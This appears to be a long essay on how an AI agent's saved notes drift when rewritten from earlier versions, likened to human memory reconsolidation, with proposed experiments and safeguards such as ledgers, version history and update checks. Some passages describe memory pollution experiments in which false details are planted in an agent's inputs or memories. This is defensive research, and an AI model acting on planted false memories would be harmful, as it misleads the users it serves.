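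Frequent use could do harm even if nobody edits the stored records, as with the remarks that the shop's agent might save. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, agents tend to produce a very similar result. If the stored attempt included a mistake, the agent may repeat it and save the new attempt as well. They found that such errors can build up and make later performance worse, though they studied adding and deleting records rather than rewriting them.

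Researchers could test whether reading a note more often does more damage to it by extending the shop's comparison of working, read-only and untouched copies. Agents would consult a chosen note 0, 10 or 50 times between otherwise identical updates. Companies that run agents for months could look for the same effect in their records if they had kept every version of each note and logged each time an agent read it.

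## Whether the comparison holds, premise by premise

None of these experiments needed a theory of human memory to show that rewriting can damage notes. Comparing agents with people involves a further claim, that notes go wrong for much the same reason as memories do. The argument runs like this:

1. Recalling a memory alters it.
2. An agent that rewrites its notes when it consults them does something relevantly similar.
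3. The alterations tend to be distortions.
4. So such an agent will show distortion through use, and its notes will end up worse than if it had left them alone.

This argument is an analogy, so it works only if whatever distorts memories in people is also present in agents. We might learn a good deal about text files from human memories if those memories change because each recall starts from the version that earlier recalls produced, but we would learn nothing if they changed only because neurons have to rebuild proteins.

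### Does recalling a memory alter it?

The argument seems to depend most on reconsolidation, the only one of the three human effects in which recall itself opens the stored trace to change. But the evidence for reconsolidation is the weakest of the three, and its best-known demonstration in people did not replicate. Hardwicke and colleagues wanted to find out whether the original typing result came from a damaged trace or a temporary failure of retrieval, but they did not find the effect.

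The argument can still hold with a weaker first premise, that recalling something affects what a person later remembers. The picture experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this premise well, since practice at recalling a picture made people more likely to accept a similar one as the original. The weaker premise holds whether the practice changed an old memory trace or added a new one.

Under the weaker premise, though, recall may only add a new trace that competes with the old one, which would make human memory resemble an agent that adds notes and keeps the originals. An agent that overwrites a note is riskier because it destroys the earlier version. Nobody has shown that ordinary recall does this in people, so the human effect with the better evidence matches the safer kind of agent.

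The misinformation effect occurs without any earlier recall, and across many studies an earlier memory test made no significant difference to it on average. The effect therefore can't be used as evidence that recalling a memory distorts it.

### Is rewriting a note like recalling a memory?

A program can read a file repeatedly without changing it. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) describes an agent's retrieval and writing as coupled, but a designer can remove the writing and keep the retrieval, which nobody can do for a person.

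This is a serious objection, but it would also count against the animal evidence. In rats, recalling a fear and making it changeable also appear to be separate steps, since one drug protected the memory from disruption without preventing recall. The comparison depends on whether the two steps happen together. In the shop's agent they always do, because its designer made it save after every reading. The similarity therefore holds only for agents built that way.

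Changes to a file are also much easier to check than changes to a memory. Psychologists still dispute whether false information overwrites a memory, but anyone who kept both versions of a note can compare them. This makes the analogy less useful, though it doesn't make the two processes less alike, because we don't have to infer what a program did to a file from experiments on people.

The comparison with reconsolidation fails completely on timing. A recalled memory is supposed to become stable again within hours, but a note is as easy to overwrite a year after the agent reads it as a minute after. If the shop's agent waited six hours between reading the customer's line and rewriting it, the delay would not protect the words "for now". An agent's context window is also unlike the reconsolidation window, because its length is measured in tokens rather than hours. Other text in the context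 window may influence the next version of a note, but the stored file is just as easy to change when the note is outside that window.

Even without the biology, human memory and an agent's notes both form a chain in which each version comes from the last one and from the assumptions of whoever rebuilds it. The proof by Griffiths and Kalish applies to such chains whether the learners are people or programs. But on this basis, the closest human case is a line of people passing on a story, rather than one person remembering it. Someone who retells a story may still remember some of the original, but an agent that has only its last version can't consult the original, just as the tenth person in the line can't.

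### Are the alterations mostly distortions?

Recall often helps a memory more than it harms it, and rewriting notes can also do more good than harm. In *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026), a model marks an old fact as superseded when a newer one replaces it. The old fact stays in the archive, but the agent ignores it unless a question concerns the past. In one set of comparisons, the version of the system without this kind of forgetting scored lowest.

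An agent with limited room for notes may also have no better option than to rewrite them. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night the model added, updated or merged notes, within a limit that rose to 117,000 tokens, about a tenth of everything it had seen by the end. It then answered 76% of questions about the conversations correctly, compared with 14% for an agent that kept only the most recent messages that would fit. Most of that gap comes from the size limit, since the second agent had thrown away nearly everything from earlier days, but any agent that works for long enough will face such a limit.

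Some rewrites also lose little. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), models analysed data and rewrote their working notes as they went, and after every rewrite most of them still had 92–100% of the values they had computed. Reading old material can also help with the writing. The system in *Remember by Asking* (2026) asks itself general questions before it saves anything and looks up the relevant parts of the conversation, so that it is less likely to overlook something important.

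So the premise is false as a general claim about updating notes. A narrower claim looks much safer. In most of these examples the rewrite had something to gain, such as newer facts, the original conversation or a smaller file. The shop's agent has only its last version of the line and a message about a sofa. Let *X* be what the customer said and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on be the successive versions of the note. If the agent writes each version from the one before, without any new information about what she said, then:

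*I*(*X*; *M*₂) ≤ *I*(*X*; *M*₁)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which reading the note reduces our uncertainty about what she said. Rewriting the note can reduce that amount but can't increase it. The note may still become more useful, because a clearer line is easier to find and understand. It can also become more accurate if the model corrects an obvious slip. But most of these gains are available on the first rewrite, while the losses can continue as long as the agent keeps editing.

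One could still object to the word "distortion", because losing a fact is different from getting it wrong. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude had 2,000 facts about drugs in its context, and a summary then compressed them to about 1/37 of their original size. When asked about 20 of the facts, Claude got 8 right and reported that the other 12 were missing.

That test was small and involved only one compression, but the type of fact probably matters more. A fact about a drug stands alone, so losing it leaves a gap that the model can detect. Losing a qualifier, however, often introduces an error. If "for now" is dropped from "prefers email for now", the remaining sentence looks complete but overstates what the customer said.

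Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, looked for changes of this kind. In one conversation, a woman called Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy and separately described her friends as supportive. The note recorded that she was actively building the academy and that her friends supported the project. Liu and Zhao also followed notes through repeated rewriting and counted those that had changed when something happened, or whether it was planned, uncertain or real:

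| Model | Type of change | When first written | By the fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma | Plan, possibility or fact | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | Timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | Plan, possibility or fact | 12.0% | 92.6% |

These increases are too large to ignore, but they don't isolate the effect of rewriting. The later rounds didn't cover exactly the same set of notes as the first, and some settings also differed, so Liu and Zhao call the trend descriptive and don't claim that rewriting caused it.

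Missing notes can do as much harm as distorted ones. When Liu and Zhao replaced a correct note with a distorted one, failures on questions that depended on it rose by between 84 and 93 percentage points across three models. Removing the note instead raised failures by between 93 and nearly 100 points. Outside a test, an agent can ask the customer for a fact it knows it lacks, but it has no reason to ask if it has a confidently worded false note.

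### Why the same error counts for more in a file

The argument's conclusion is about *D*, the comparison with an item left alone. A human memory fades when left alone, so recall can introduce a few errors and still leave the memory better than it would have been. A file left alone doesn't change, so rewriting it prevents no forgetting, and if twenty rewrites lose one detail from the customer's note, the note is worse than the untouched copy.

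This difference makes use more likely to distort memory in an agent that rewrites its notes than in a person, even if the agent's individual errors are smaller. Evidence about how well people remember what they practise gives little reassurance about such agents, because much of the benefit of practice comes from slowing a decline that files don't undergo.

Designers can reintroduce forgetting, however. When the notes in Zou's experiment exceeded the limit, software deleted details from the least important notes first and, among equally important ones, from those the model had written least recently. Frequent rewriting therefore helped protect a note from deletion. In a system like that, use could protect a note overall (a negative *D*) while slowly changing its wording, much as practice preserves both the true and false parts of a story.

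### Four agents and one customer

To see what the argument gets right, suppose four agents each start with a saved copy of the furniture shop customer's full message and a note that reads "Prefers email for now; on night shifts until spring and asleep in the day." She then writes twenty times about her sofa and never mentions her shifts again.

If the agent only reads its note, the note doesn't change over the twenty messages. The agent may still make mistakes, such as misreading the line or continuing to email her in the summer because nobody has told it that spring is over. But it would make the same mistakes if it were opening the note for the first time, so *D* is zero. The argument doesn't apply to this agent, because reading without saving is not relevantly similar to a recall that changes the memory.

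An agent that reads and appends leaves the original note alone but saves a short remark after each message, such as "Customer prefers email, replied by email." After twenty messages, it has one note that includes the reason for her preference and twenty that don't. If a search returned five of the 21 at random, it would include the original only about 24% of the time. Real searches aren't random, and a good one might favour the fuller note, but a search might equally favour recent notes. The agent's answers could therefore get worse with use even though nothing in the store has been lost.

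This agent most resembles a person under multiple trace theory. The damage is a retrieval failure, so the shop could repair it by searching differently.

The argument reaches the right conclusion about an agent that rewrites its note from the last version. By the twentieth message, the note may read "Email only", with no sign of what was lost. Each edit can lose something, and no later edit can recover it because the agent never looks at her first message, which is still on file. These facts about the agent are enough to support the conclusion, so the argument doesn't need its first premise, about human memory.

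Many agents share part of this design. When a long task fills the context window, they replace the earlier text with a summary, a step known as compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) lists six widely used agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, that build each new summary on the previous one. But these agents rewrite their text because it has become too long, while the shop's agent edits a line because it has just read it.

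**The agent that rewrites from the original record** goes back to the customer's first message every time and writes a new note from it. It reads and saves exactly as often as the agent that ends up with "Email only". But as in the sofa example, its mistakes don't build up, so the twentieth note should be about as good as the first.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) reports an experiment that comes close to comparing the last two agents. An agent read a long document in pieces, came across twelve facts, and compacted its working notes from time to time. When it overwrote the notes with a summary, it recalled only 33–56% of the facts at the end, and it did worst when it compacted most often. When it could go back to the source, it recalled about 95% however often it compacted. The comparison is not exact, because the second version retrieved lost facts instead of rewriting its notes from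 the source, but the result supports the idea that access to the source stops losses from building up.

The second premise is too broad. An agent that goes back to the original record each time it rewrites its notes still meets the premise, because it rewrites them whenever it consults them, yet its errors should not grow with use. The premise should cover only agents that rewrite their notes from the previous version of those notes.

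### Matching the human effects to agents

Each human effect has a rough counterpart among agents, but they belong to different designs:

| Human effect | Nearest counterpart in an agent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsolidation | Overwriting a note after reading it | A file is always changeable, with no need for a reminder or surprise |
| Misinformation effect | False material in the context when the agent saves a note | The false material may be there when the agent first writes the note |
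| Retrieval-induced distortion | Saving the agent's own answers beside the original | Software can label which version came first |
| Serial reproduction, in which people pass on a story | Rewriting a note from its last version | One model may do all the rewriting, so different people's biases can't offset one another |

The misinformation effect has the closest experimental counterpart. Zou also ran versions of the ten-day test in which some messages were altered before the nightly rewrite. In some versions, the altered messages had one or two plausible false details or had been swapped for older messages, and in others they contained passages from *Moby-Dick*. False details in 40% of the messages reduced correct answers from 76% to 60%. Passages from *Moby-Dick* in 40% of the messages made no difference on average. In the one run Zou checked, the model had written 112 notes marking text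 as corrupted and had stored none of the novel.

Many answers appeared in more than one message, so the model sometimes saw both the true detail and a false one. When at least one true copy survived, the model later answered 79% of the questions correctly if the other copies had been replaced with text from *Moby-Dick*, but only 40% if they had been replaced with false details. The two sets of questions were different, with 57 in one and 67 in the other, but the gap is wide. An agent that rewrites its notes from the original record faces a similar risk, because a model that can see the truth may still choose a plausible alternative.

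One explanation for such errors in people is source confusion. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that save content from social settings without a reliable record of its source. It also cites the sleeper effect, in which a claim from an untrustworthy source keeps its influence after people have forgotten who made it. A note that has lost the word "reportedly" could influence an agent in the same way.

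None of this is distortion through use. Zou's false details caused errors when the model wrote up the day, and would have done so even if it had never consulted the notes before. In the experiments with *24*, an earlier memory test made people easier to mislead. The equivalent would be an agent that becomes more likely to accept a false detail because it has just read the correct note.

People who study a list of related words often later claim to have seen another related word that was never on it. Zou's agent never made this mistake in any version of the test. Zou explains that a word nobody wrote into the notes can't be read back from them. People can produce a false memory by association as they recall the list, and perhaps then keep it. An agent with a good written list has less need to guess, so some of the ways human memory becomes distorted may hardly apply to it.

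### An experiment that separates reading from saving

The final step of the argument is about use, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Song and colleagues measured how consulting a note by itself affects its wording. The reconsolidation test in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* suits the comparison with *24*, but it depends on new evidence, so it can't show how reading a note affects it without any.

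*Memoir* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026), which is unrelated to the MEMOIR system for agents, did compare reading with reading and writing, but in a small neural network instead of a set of notes. The network consults a memory several times while working out an answer. One version could rewrite the memory at each step, and the other could write only between answers. After 240 rounds of training, the version that only read while working recalled 66% of the test items, and the other recalled 52%. After 960 rounds, both recalled everything. The version that wrote while working also made about seven times as many writes, so its slower learning could have come from the number of writes instead of their timing. An experiment on notes would have to keep the number of saves equal.

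Researchers could start with 400 short notes, each with the original message it came from, and assign them at random to four equal groups:

- Nobody touches the note.
- The agent consults the note to answer a message but can't save anything.
- A model tidies and saves the note on a schedule, with no message to answer.
- The agent consults the note to answer a message, then tidies and saves it.

The messages would contain nothing new about the facts in the notes, and the two groups that consult notes would get the same messages. The two groups that save notes would do so equally often. After 1, 10 and 50 rounds, a fresh copy of the model would answer the same questions from every note, including questions that depend on a qualifier, such as whether to phone the customer in July. The researchers would also compare each note with the original message, since a model can give a wrong answer from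 an accurate note.

A model has to load a note in order to tidy it, so the scheduled group is not free of reading. It is free of use, and that makes it possible to split *D* for the agent that does both:

*D* = (*E*(consulted and rewritten) − *E*(rewritten only)) + (*E*(rewritten only) − *E*(left alone))

The first bracket is the increase in the error rate from consulting a note as well as rewriting it, and the second is the increase from rewriting alone. Suppose the error rate is 5% for notes left alone, 25% for those only rewritten, and 35% for those both consulted and rewritten. *D* is then 30 percentage points, of which 20 come from rewriting and 10 from consulting.

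People who agree that agents' notes get worse can still expect different results:

| View | Rewritten only | Consulted and rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting alone does the damage | Worse with each round | The same as rewritten only |
| Each message skews the edit | Worse with each round | Worse than rewritten only |
| Use shows the model what matters | Worse with each round | Better than rewritten only |
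| Rewriting soon settles down | Worse at first, then steady | Worse at first, then steady |

A message might skew an edit by making one part of a note look more important. After answering a question about a delivery date, the model might keep everything about deliveries and trim the rest. This would be the closest parallel in agents to the idea that recall itself changes human memories. But messages could also improve edits if the model can tell from them which details customers' requests depend on.

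Some evidence suggests that notes might settle, meaning that further rewriting would change them little. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model paraphrasing a sentence over and over soon begins to alternate between two similar versions. If notes behave the same way, 50 rounds of rewriting would do little more damage than ten. But a model tidying a note may shorten it as well as reword it, and the version a note settles on can be false.

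On all four views, notes that the agent reads but can't save changes to should be no worse than notes it doesn't read. If they were worse, the most likely cause would be a hidden write, such as software that stores the agent's replies as new memories.

Rewriting probably causes most of the damage, with the messages adding a little. Some of the notes described earlier became vague after a model repeatedly rewrote them with no new information and no customer question. But this is a guess, because nobody has yet measured the two effects separately in notes like these.

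One more group would directly test the comparison with reconsolidation. The agent would consult each note, wait six hours, and then rewrite it. The original exchange would be loaded again before the rewrite so that the model's input is the same as it would have been without the delay. The delay should protect the notes if they behave like the memories in reconsolidation theory, and make no difference if they behave like files.

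Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. With 100 notes in each of the four main groups, 50 rounds would take about 20,000 model calls, not counting the final questions. Zou made about as many calls, with far longer texts, for roughly $2,000.

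## Ways to use notes without altering them

The furniture shop can protect its customer's note without waiting for that experiment. It could stop the agent from saving changes when it reads the note, or keep her original message so that someone can correct any errors the agent introduces. Every safeguard has drawbacks, and an agent can still give a bad answer from an unaltered note.

### Reading without permission to write

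The simplest safeguard is to let the agent search and load notes, but not overwrite them, while it answers customers. A separate process that can write to the notes runs only when a customer supplies new information.

A store that nobody edits is very reliable. *Memory in the Loop* (Khan, 2026) reports that a store kept all 244 facts written to it, and that every recall failure came from how the agent searched. Different notes can also have different permissions. AAIF's *Agent memory* recommends separating approved instructions, lasting information and temporary working notes. The shop could lock the instructions and lasting information and let the agent write freely in the working notes.

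The lock also has to cover the agent's saved replies, and it delays updates. If a user writes that she has moved and asks about her delivery ten minutes later, the agent may still have her old address.

*Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats retrieving, consolidating, forgetting and doing nothing as separate actions. A small program learns from the agent's successes and failures which action to take. In one comparison, agents with this program completed 67.9% of ALFWorld's household chores, while the next best system completed 59.7%. But the program also chose how much to retrieve and reused plans that had worked before, so the gain may have little to do with separating reading from rewriting.

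### Two stores, one of them permanent

Locking a note preserves any mistake made when the agent first wrote it. The shop can guard against this by keeping raw episodes, including the customer's own messages, beside the short notes. In the puzzle experiments, raw episodes were also more useful than rewritten lessons.

Keeping full records of interactions can take little computation at first. *RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues) stores interactions as they arrive and uses a small embedding model to make them searchable, without running a language model on each one. However, the records keep growing and contain private details that a short note might leave out.

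One argument for having two stores comes from neuroscience. In 1995, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems, which starts from a problem in neural networks. A network that learns something new quickly may lose older knowledge by changing the connections that store it. They argued that the brain avoids this because the hippocampus quickly records separate episodes, while the neocortex slowly learns what many episodes have in common. Replaying new episodes among old ones lets the neocortex learn from them without losing older knowledge.

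This argument only partly applies to agents, because saving one text file doesn't disturb the others. The problem returns when a model combines many records into one lesson. In the puzzle experiments, showing the model all the puzzles together helped. This is a little like mixing old and new episodes in replay. Those experiments are a better reason to keep two stores than the theory is.

### Rebuilding notes from the record

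The shop can also use the raw episodes to rebuild a note that has changed too much. Lam and colleagues include this in SSGM (Stability and Safety-Governed Memory), a framework they proposed in March 2026. SSGM keeps a ledger, an append-only log of what the agent observed, alongside the notes that the agent can edit. Software periodically corrects the notes against the ledger.

They define drift as:

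δ = 1 − sim(*E*(notes), *E*(truth))

*E* turns text into an embedding, and sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Nobody has a perfect record of the truth, so in practice the ledger takes its place. The measure takes little compute, but it may not detect when a note has lost a hedge.

If each rewrite adds at most ε of drift, *T* rewrites add at most *T*ε. If software corrects the notes every *N* rewrites, the total stays below about *N*ε plus any error the correction leaves. With ε at 0.01, a hundred rewrites could add as much as 1.0 of drift, but correcting the notes after every ten would limit it to 0.1 plus the leftover error.

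The proof assumes that the correction works, which is the hardest part to get right. A model that misreads the customer's message may misread it again every time it rebuilds the note. The formula also gives only an upper limit on drift. Drift on this measure can't exceed 2, so uncorrected drift can't keep growing at the constant rate that Lam and colleagues expect.

The paper proposes tests of SSGM but doesn't report any results. Its example of a taste for mildly spicy food that grows with each rewrite is an illustration rather than a measured result.

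Rebuilding also means reading the record again, which could be slow for a customer with ten years of messages. The shop could rebuild notes overnight, or only after a note has been edited several times.

### Smaller edits and a way back

Software can limit how much each edit changes, for example by letting the agent replace only one line at a time. Storing a person's preferred contact method, the reason for it and its end date in separate fields would give more protection.

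The evidence for small edits is mixed. GPT-5.4 did better when it could not edit its old lessons, but in DELEGATE-52 editing tools made the damage worse, partly because models often rewrote whole files anyway. The software therefore needs to enforce a limit on the size of edits. Even then, an edit as small as changing "Prefers email for now" to "Prefers email" makes a temporary preference look permanent.

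A version history would let the shop undo that edit. Each time a note changes, the software keeps the old wording, the date and a link to the message that prompted the change. Text takes little space, so the main drawback is that someone has to notice the mistake and look up the old wording.

Linking notes to their source messages makes them easier to check because a reviewer can compare a note with one message instead of years of correspondence. But a link may point to only part of the evidence. Liu and Zhao therefore designed an audit of 400 notes that checks each one first against the evidence it cites and then against a wider set of earlier messages. The second check distinguishes unsupported notes from notes with incomplete links.

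The agent also needs to know which version is current. *A-TMA* (2026) describes a system that keeps an old fact, marks the one that now applies, and records how the two are related. If the customer returned to day shifts, the system would keep her night shifts as a past fact. If she only added that the shop could phone on Saturdays, both facts would stay current, because the second qualifies the first without replacing it.

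### Checking an update before saving it

SSGM would also check each update against a set of protected facts. If *M* is the current set of notes and Δ is the proposed update, the rule is:

new notes = *M* ∪ Δ, if Δ doesn't contradict the protected facts

new notes = *M*, otherwise

This check could stop an agent from recording an invented claim that the customer hates email. But "Prefers email" is consistent with "Prefers email for now", so the check would allow an edit that drops the qualifier. If her night shifts were a protected fact, the check could also block a genuine change, because her message about returning to days would contradict that fact. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give the example of a user who changes address.

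The shop could instead allow a change only when new evidence contradicts the note. None of the twenty sofa messages would justify changing the line about email, but a message about day shifts would. This rule resembles the proposal that a human memory becomes changeable only after a prediction error. The software could enforce it by requiring the agent to cite the message that justifies each edit and having a second model check that the message supports the edit.

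A model may detect a contradiction and still handle it badly. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) found that models were better at recognising conflicting memories than at lowering their confidence or asking the user for clarification. Summarising can also hide a conflict before anyone checks for it, if the notes include only one side.

### Training a model to make better updates

Another approach is to train the model that edits the notes. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, trained a model with about four billion parameters to read a long text in pieces and update its notes after each one. The model could write, revise or delete a note, or do nothing.

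A second model, the verifier, scored every update from 0 to 1. It checked whether the notes included the important new information (coverage) and kept the old information that was still valid (preservation), and whether the evidence supported everything added or changed (faithfulness).

For each piece of text, the training procedure generated eight possible updates from the same starting notes. If the highest and lowest scores were far enough apart, training made the highest-scoring update more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. Comparing scores is useful because a score of 0.7 may mean little on its own, but a gap between 0.9 and 0.4 for the same text probably reflects a real difference. Training also rewarded notes that were short and helped answer later questions.

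On held-out questions, the trained model averaged 66.3, compared with 58.7 when the researchers left out the verifier's score as a reward. GPT-4o-mini also judged individual updates on 463 held-out examples:

| Fault | Share of updates | Reduction from the best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out important information | 8.08% | 40.1% |
| Distorts information | 0.14% | 79.1% |
| Adds something unsupported | 0.01% | 50.0% |

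A distortion rate of 0.14% is about one in 700 updates, so a frequently updated store would still accumulate a few distortions. The judge also checked for the three faults that training had penalised, and it may have missed the same cases as the verifier.

The trained model showed a bigger weakness on a separate test, HaluMem, where it often left outdated notes unchanged. When a note needed updating, it made the correct change 46.8% of the time and missed the update 48.6% of the time. It rarely wrote anything false.

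### Changes that nobody announces

Suppose the customer writes, "I'll have to leave the office to let the driver in." She hasn't said that her night shifts are over, but a reader would probably realise that she no longer sleeps through the day. If the agent treats the old note as fixed, it will keep using a fact that her message has made doubtful.

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested changes like this with 400 scenarios. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers hid the two conversations among many unrelated ones and asked three questions about each scenario. For the cyclist, the first question was whether the user still cycled to work. The second was a request for a bicycle maintenance plan, on the assumption that they did. The third was simply a request for help planning the week's commute.

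Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the models they tested, with an average of 55.2%. The researchers' own memory system, CUPMEM, reached 68.0%:

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact is still true | 80.5% | 90.0% |
| Assumes that the old fact is still true | 22.0% | 76.5% |
| Makes an ordinary request affected by the change | 63.0% | 37.5% |

Gemini often identified a fact as out of date when asked directly, but accepted the same fact when a question assumed it. Newer models may do better.

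When new information arrives, CUPMEM looks for older notes that the information might affect, including notes on related subjects. It marks each one as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain, and later answers only from the notes it has approved. The gain is impressive because CUPMEM ran on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% by itself. But the same researchers designed both the system and the test. CUPMEM also did much worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, which are probably closest to a shop's daily work.

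*STALE* also shows that a rule that requires a contradiction can fail, because it works only if the model recognises contradictions that nobody has stated. When new evidence reached LightMem, another memory system, its search found the old evidence in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

### Old and new notes in the same search

When an agent keeps every version of a note, an old version can rank above the new one in retrieval. When *STALE* asked directly about an old fact, LightMem retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases, but the old evidence ranked first in 88.2%. This was probably partly because the question mentioned the old fact. When the request mentioned neither fact, the old evidence ranked first only 25.5% of the time.

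An agent that retrieves the right evidence may still answer wrongly if it also retrieves a conflicting memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested agents using Mem0 with a small model. They were right 70% of the time when their search returned only the factual evidence, but 36% of the time when it also returned a conflicting memory. Asking the agent "Are you sure?" did not help and often made its answers worse.

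A simple rule can help when people state changes plainly. For *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a program that always accepts the newest statement about a fact. Without any learning, it correctly answered 80.25% of the conflict questions in MemoryAgentBench, and 74.5% on the three lists of facts they had not used to develop it. But the benchmark also treats the newest statement as correct. A shop's newest message might be a joke, a mistake or a remark about someone else, and the program couldn't infer from "the office" that a customer had changed shifts.

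The store will also keep growing, which makes searches slower and adds more old material to choose from. SSGM would reduce a note's weight as time passes since its last successful retrieval:

weight = exp(−(*t*/η)^κ)

*t* is the time since the note was last retrieved, η sets how quickly the weight falls, and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a note last used 30 days ago has a weight of 37%, while one used yesterday has 97%. This clears away unused notes, but a false note can keep a high weight if it is used often. "Email only", for example, would stay near the top for as long as the customer kept writing.

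### Accurate memories that lead to wrong answers

Even a true and relevant memory can make an answer worse. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,050 tasks that a model could solve without memory, each preceded by a conversation that might mislead it. In one task, the model had to make 24 from 4, 1, 1 and 1. Without memory, Gemini 3 Flash used a factorial (4! = 24). After seeing earlier puzzles solved with basic arithmetic, it kept trying the same approach and missed the answer.

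Without memory, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 85.2% and Qwen3-30B 81.8%. With the best of five memory methods, each scored about 71%. One method gave the model the whole conversation word for word, and Gemini scored 60.7% with it, so preserving the record perfectly doesn't prevent this kind of mistake.

The content of the conversations caused the harm, not their length. On one set of tasks, the model scored 92.3% without memory and 94.4% with a conversation that contained no misleading pattern. When the conversation included an outdated rule from an earlier task, the score fell to 31.1%.

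The researchers chose these tasks to make memory harmful, so the results don't show how often it does harm in ordinary use. In 200 of the tasks, the memories included deliberately false claims. In the others, the model mostly applied something valid in one situation to a different one. A well-preserved note can therefore still lead to a bad answer, even though using it hasn't distorted it.

Wang and colleagues told the models to stay alert to these risks and to base their answers on the current request. This warning raised Gemini's scores by 11 to 15 points with three memory methods, and Qwen's by 2.5 to 4.2, without lowering either model's scores on an ordinary memory test.

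### A routine check for the shop

The shop can test its own agent by planting facts, letting the agent work, and comparing the stored versions over time:

1. Invent some customers and decide the facts about each one before writing any messages, including when each fact starts and stops being true. *Ground Truth First* (2026) uses this order, then checks that every planted fact appears in the text. Some facts should have qualifiers, and some should change without an announcement.
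2. Let the agent write its notes in a test store, and keep a copy of the first version where it can't reach it.
3. Send ordinary messages about other things. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), a planted fact has to survive 38 further sessions before the test asks about it.
4. Save every later version, and have a person compare a sample with both the first version and the original messages.
5. Ask questions that depend on the facts. Record whether the right note reached the context window and, separately, whether the agent used it correctly.

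The facts should be hard to guess. *Ground Truth First* cites a benchmark on which models could answer 70–85% of the memory questions from their training. The shop could also put a customer's current address in its order system and an outdated one in her note, to see which the agent follows. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) uses this kind of conflict to measure when a memory is worse than none.

The results would point to different repairs:

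| What the shop finds | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The first version is wrong | The agent misread or oversimplified the message | Better instructions, and a link to the message |
| A later version is wrong, with no new information | Rewriting | Lock the note, or rebuild it from the messages |
| The facts changed but the note did not | A missed update | Check new messages against related notes |
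| The note is right but never reached the context window | Search | Change how the agent searches or ranks notes |
| The agent had the right note but gave a wrong answer | How the agent used the note | Ask again without the note |

A small test can miss errors. If none of *n* independent facts goes wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That limit is 5% for 60 facts and 1% for about 300. The shop should repeat the check whenever it changes the model or the instructions for writing notes, since either could change what the agent leaves out.
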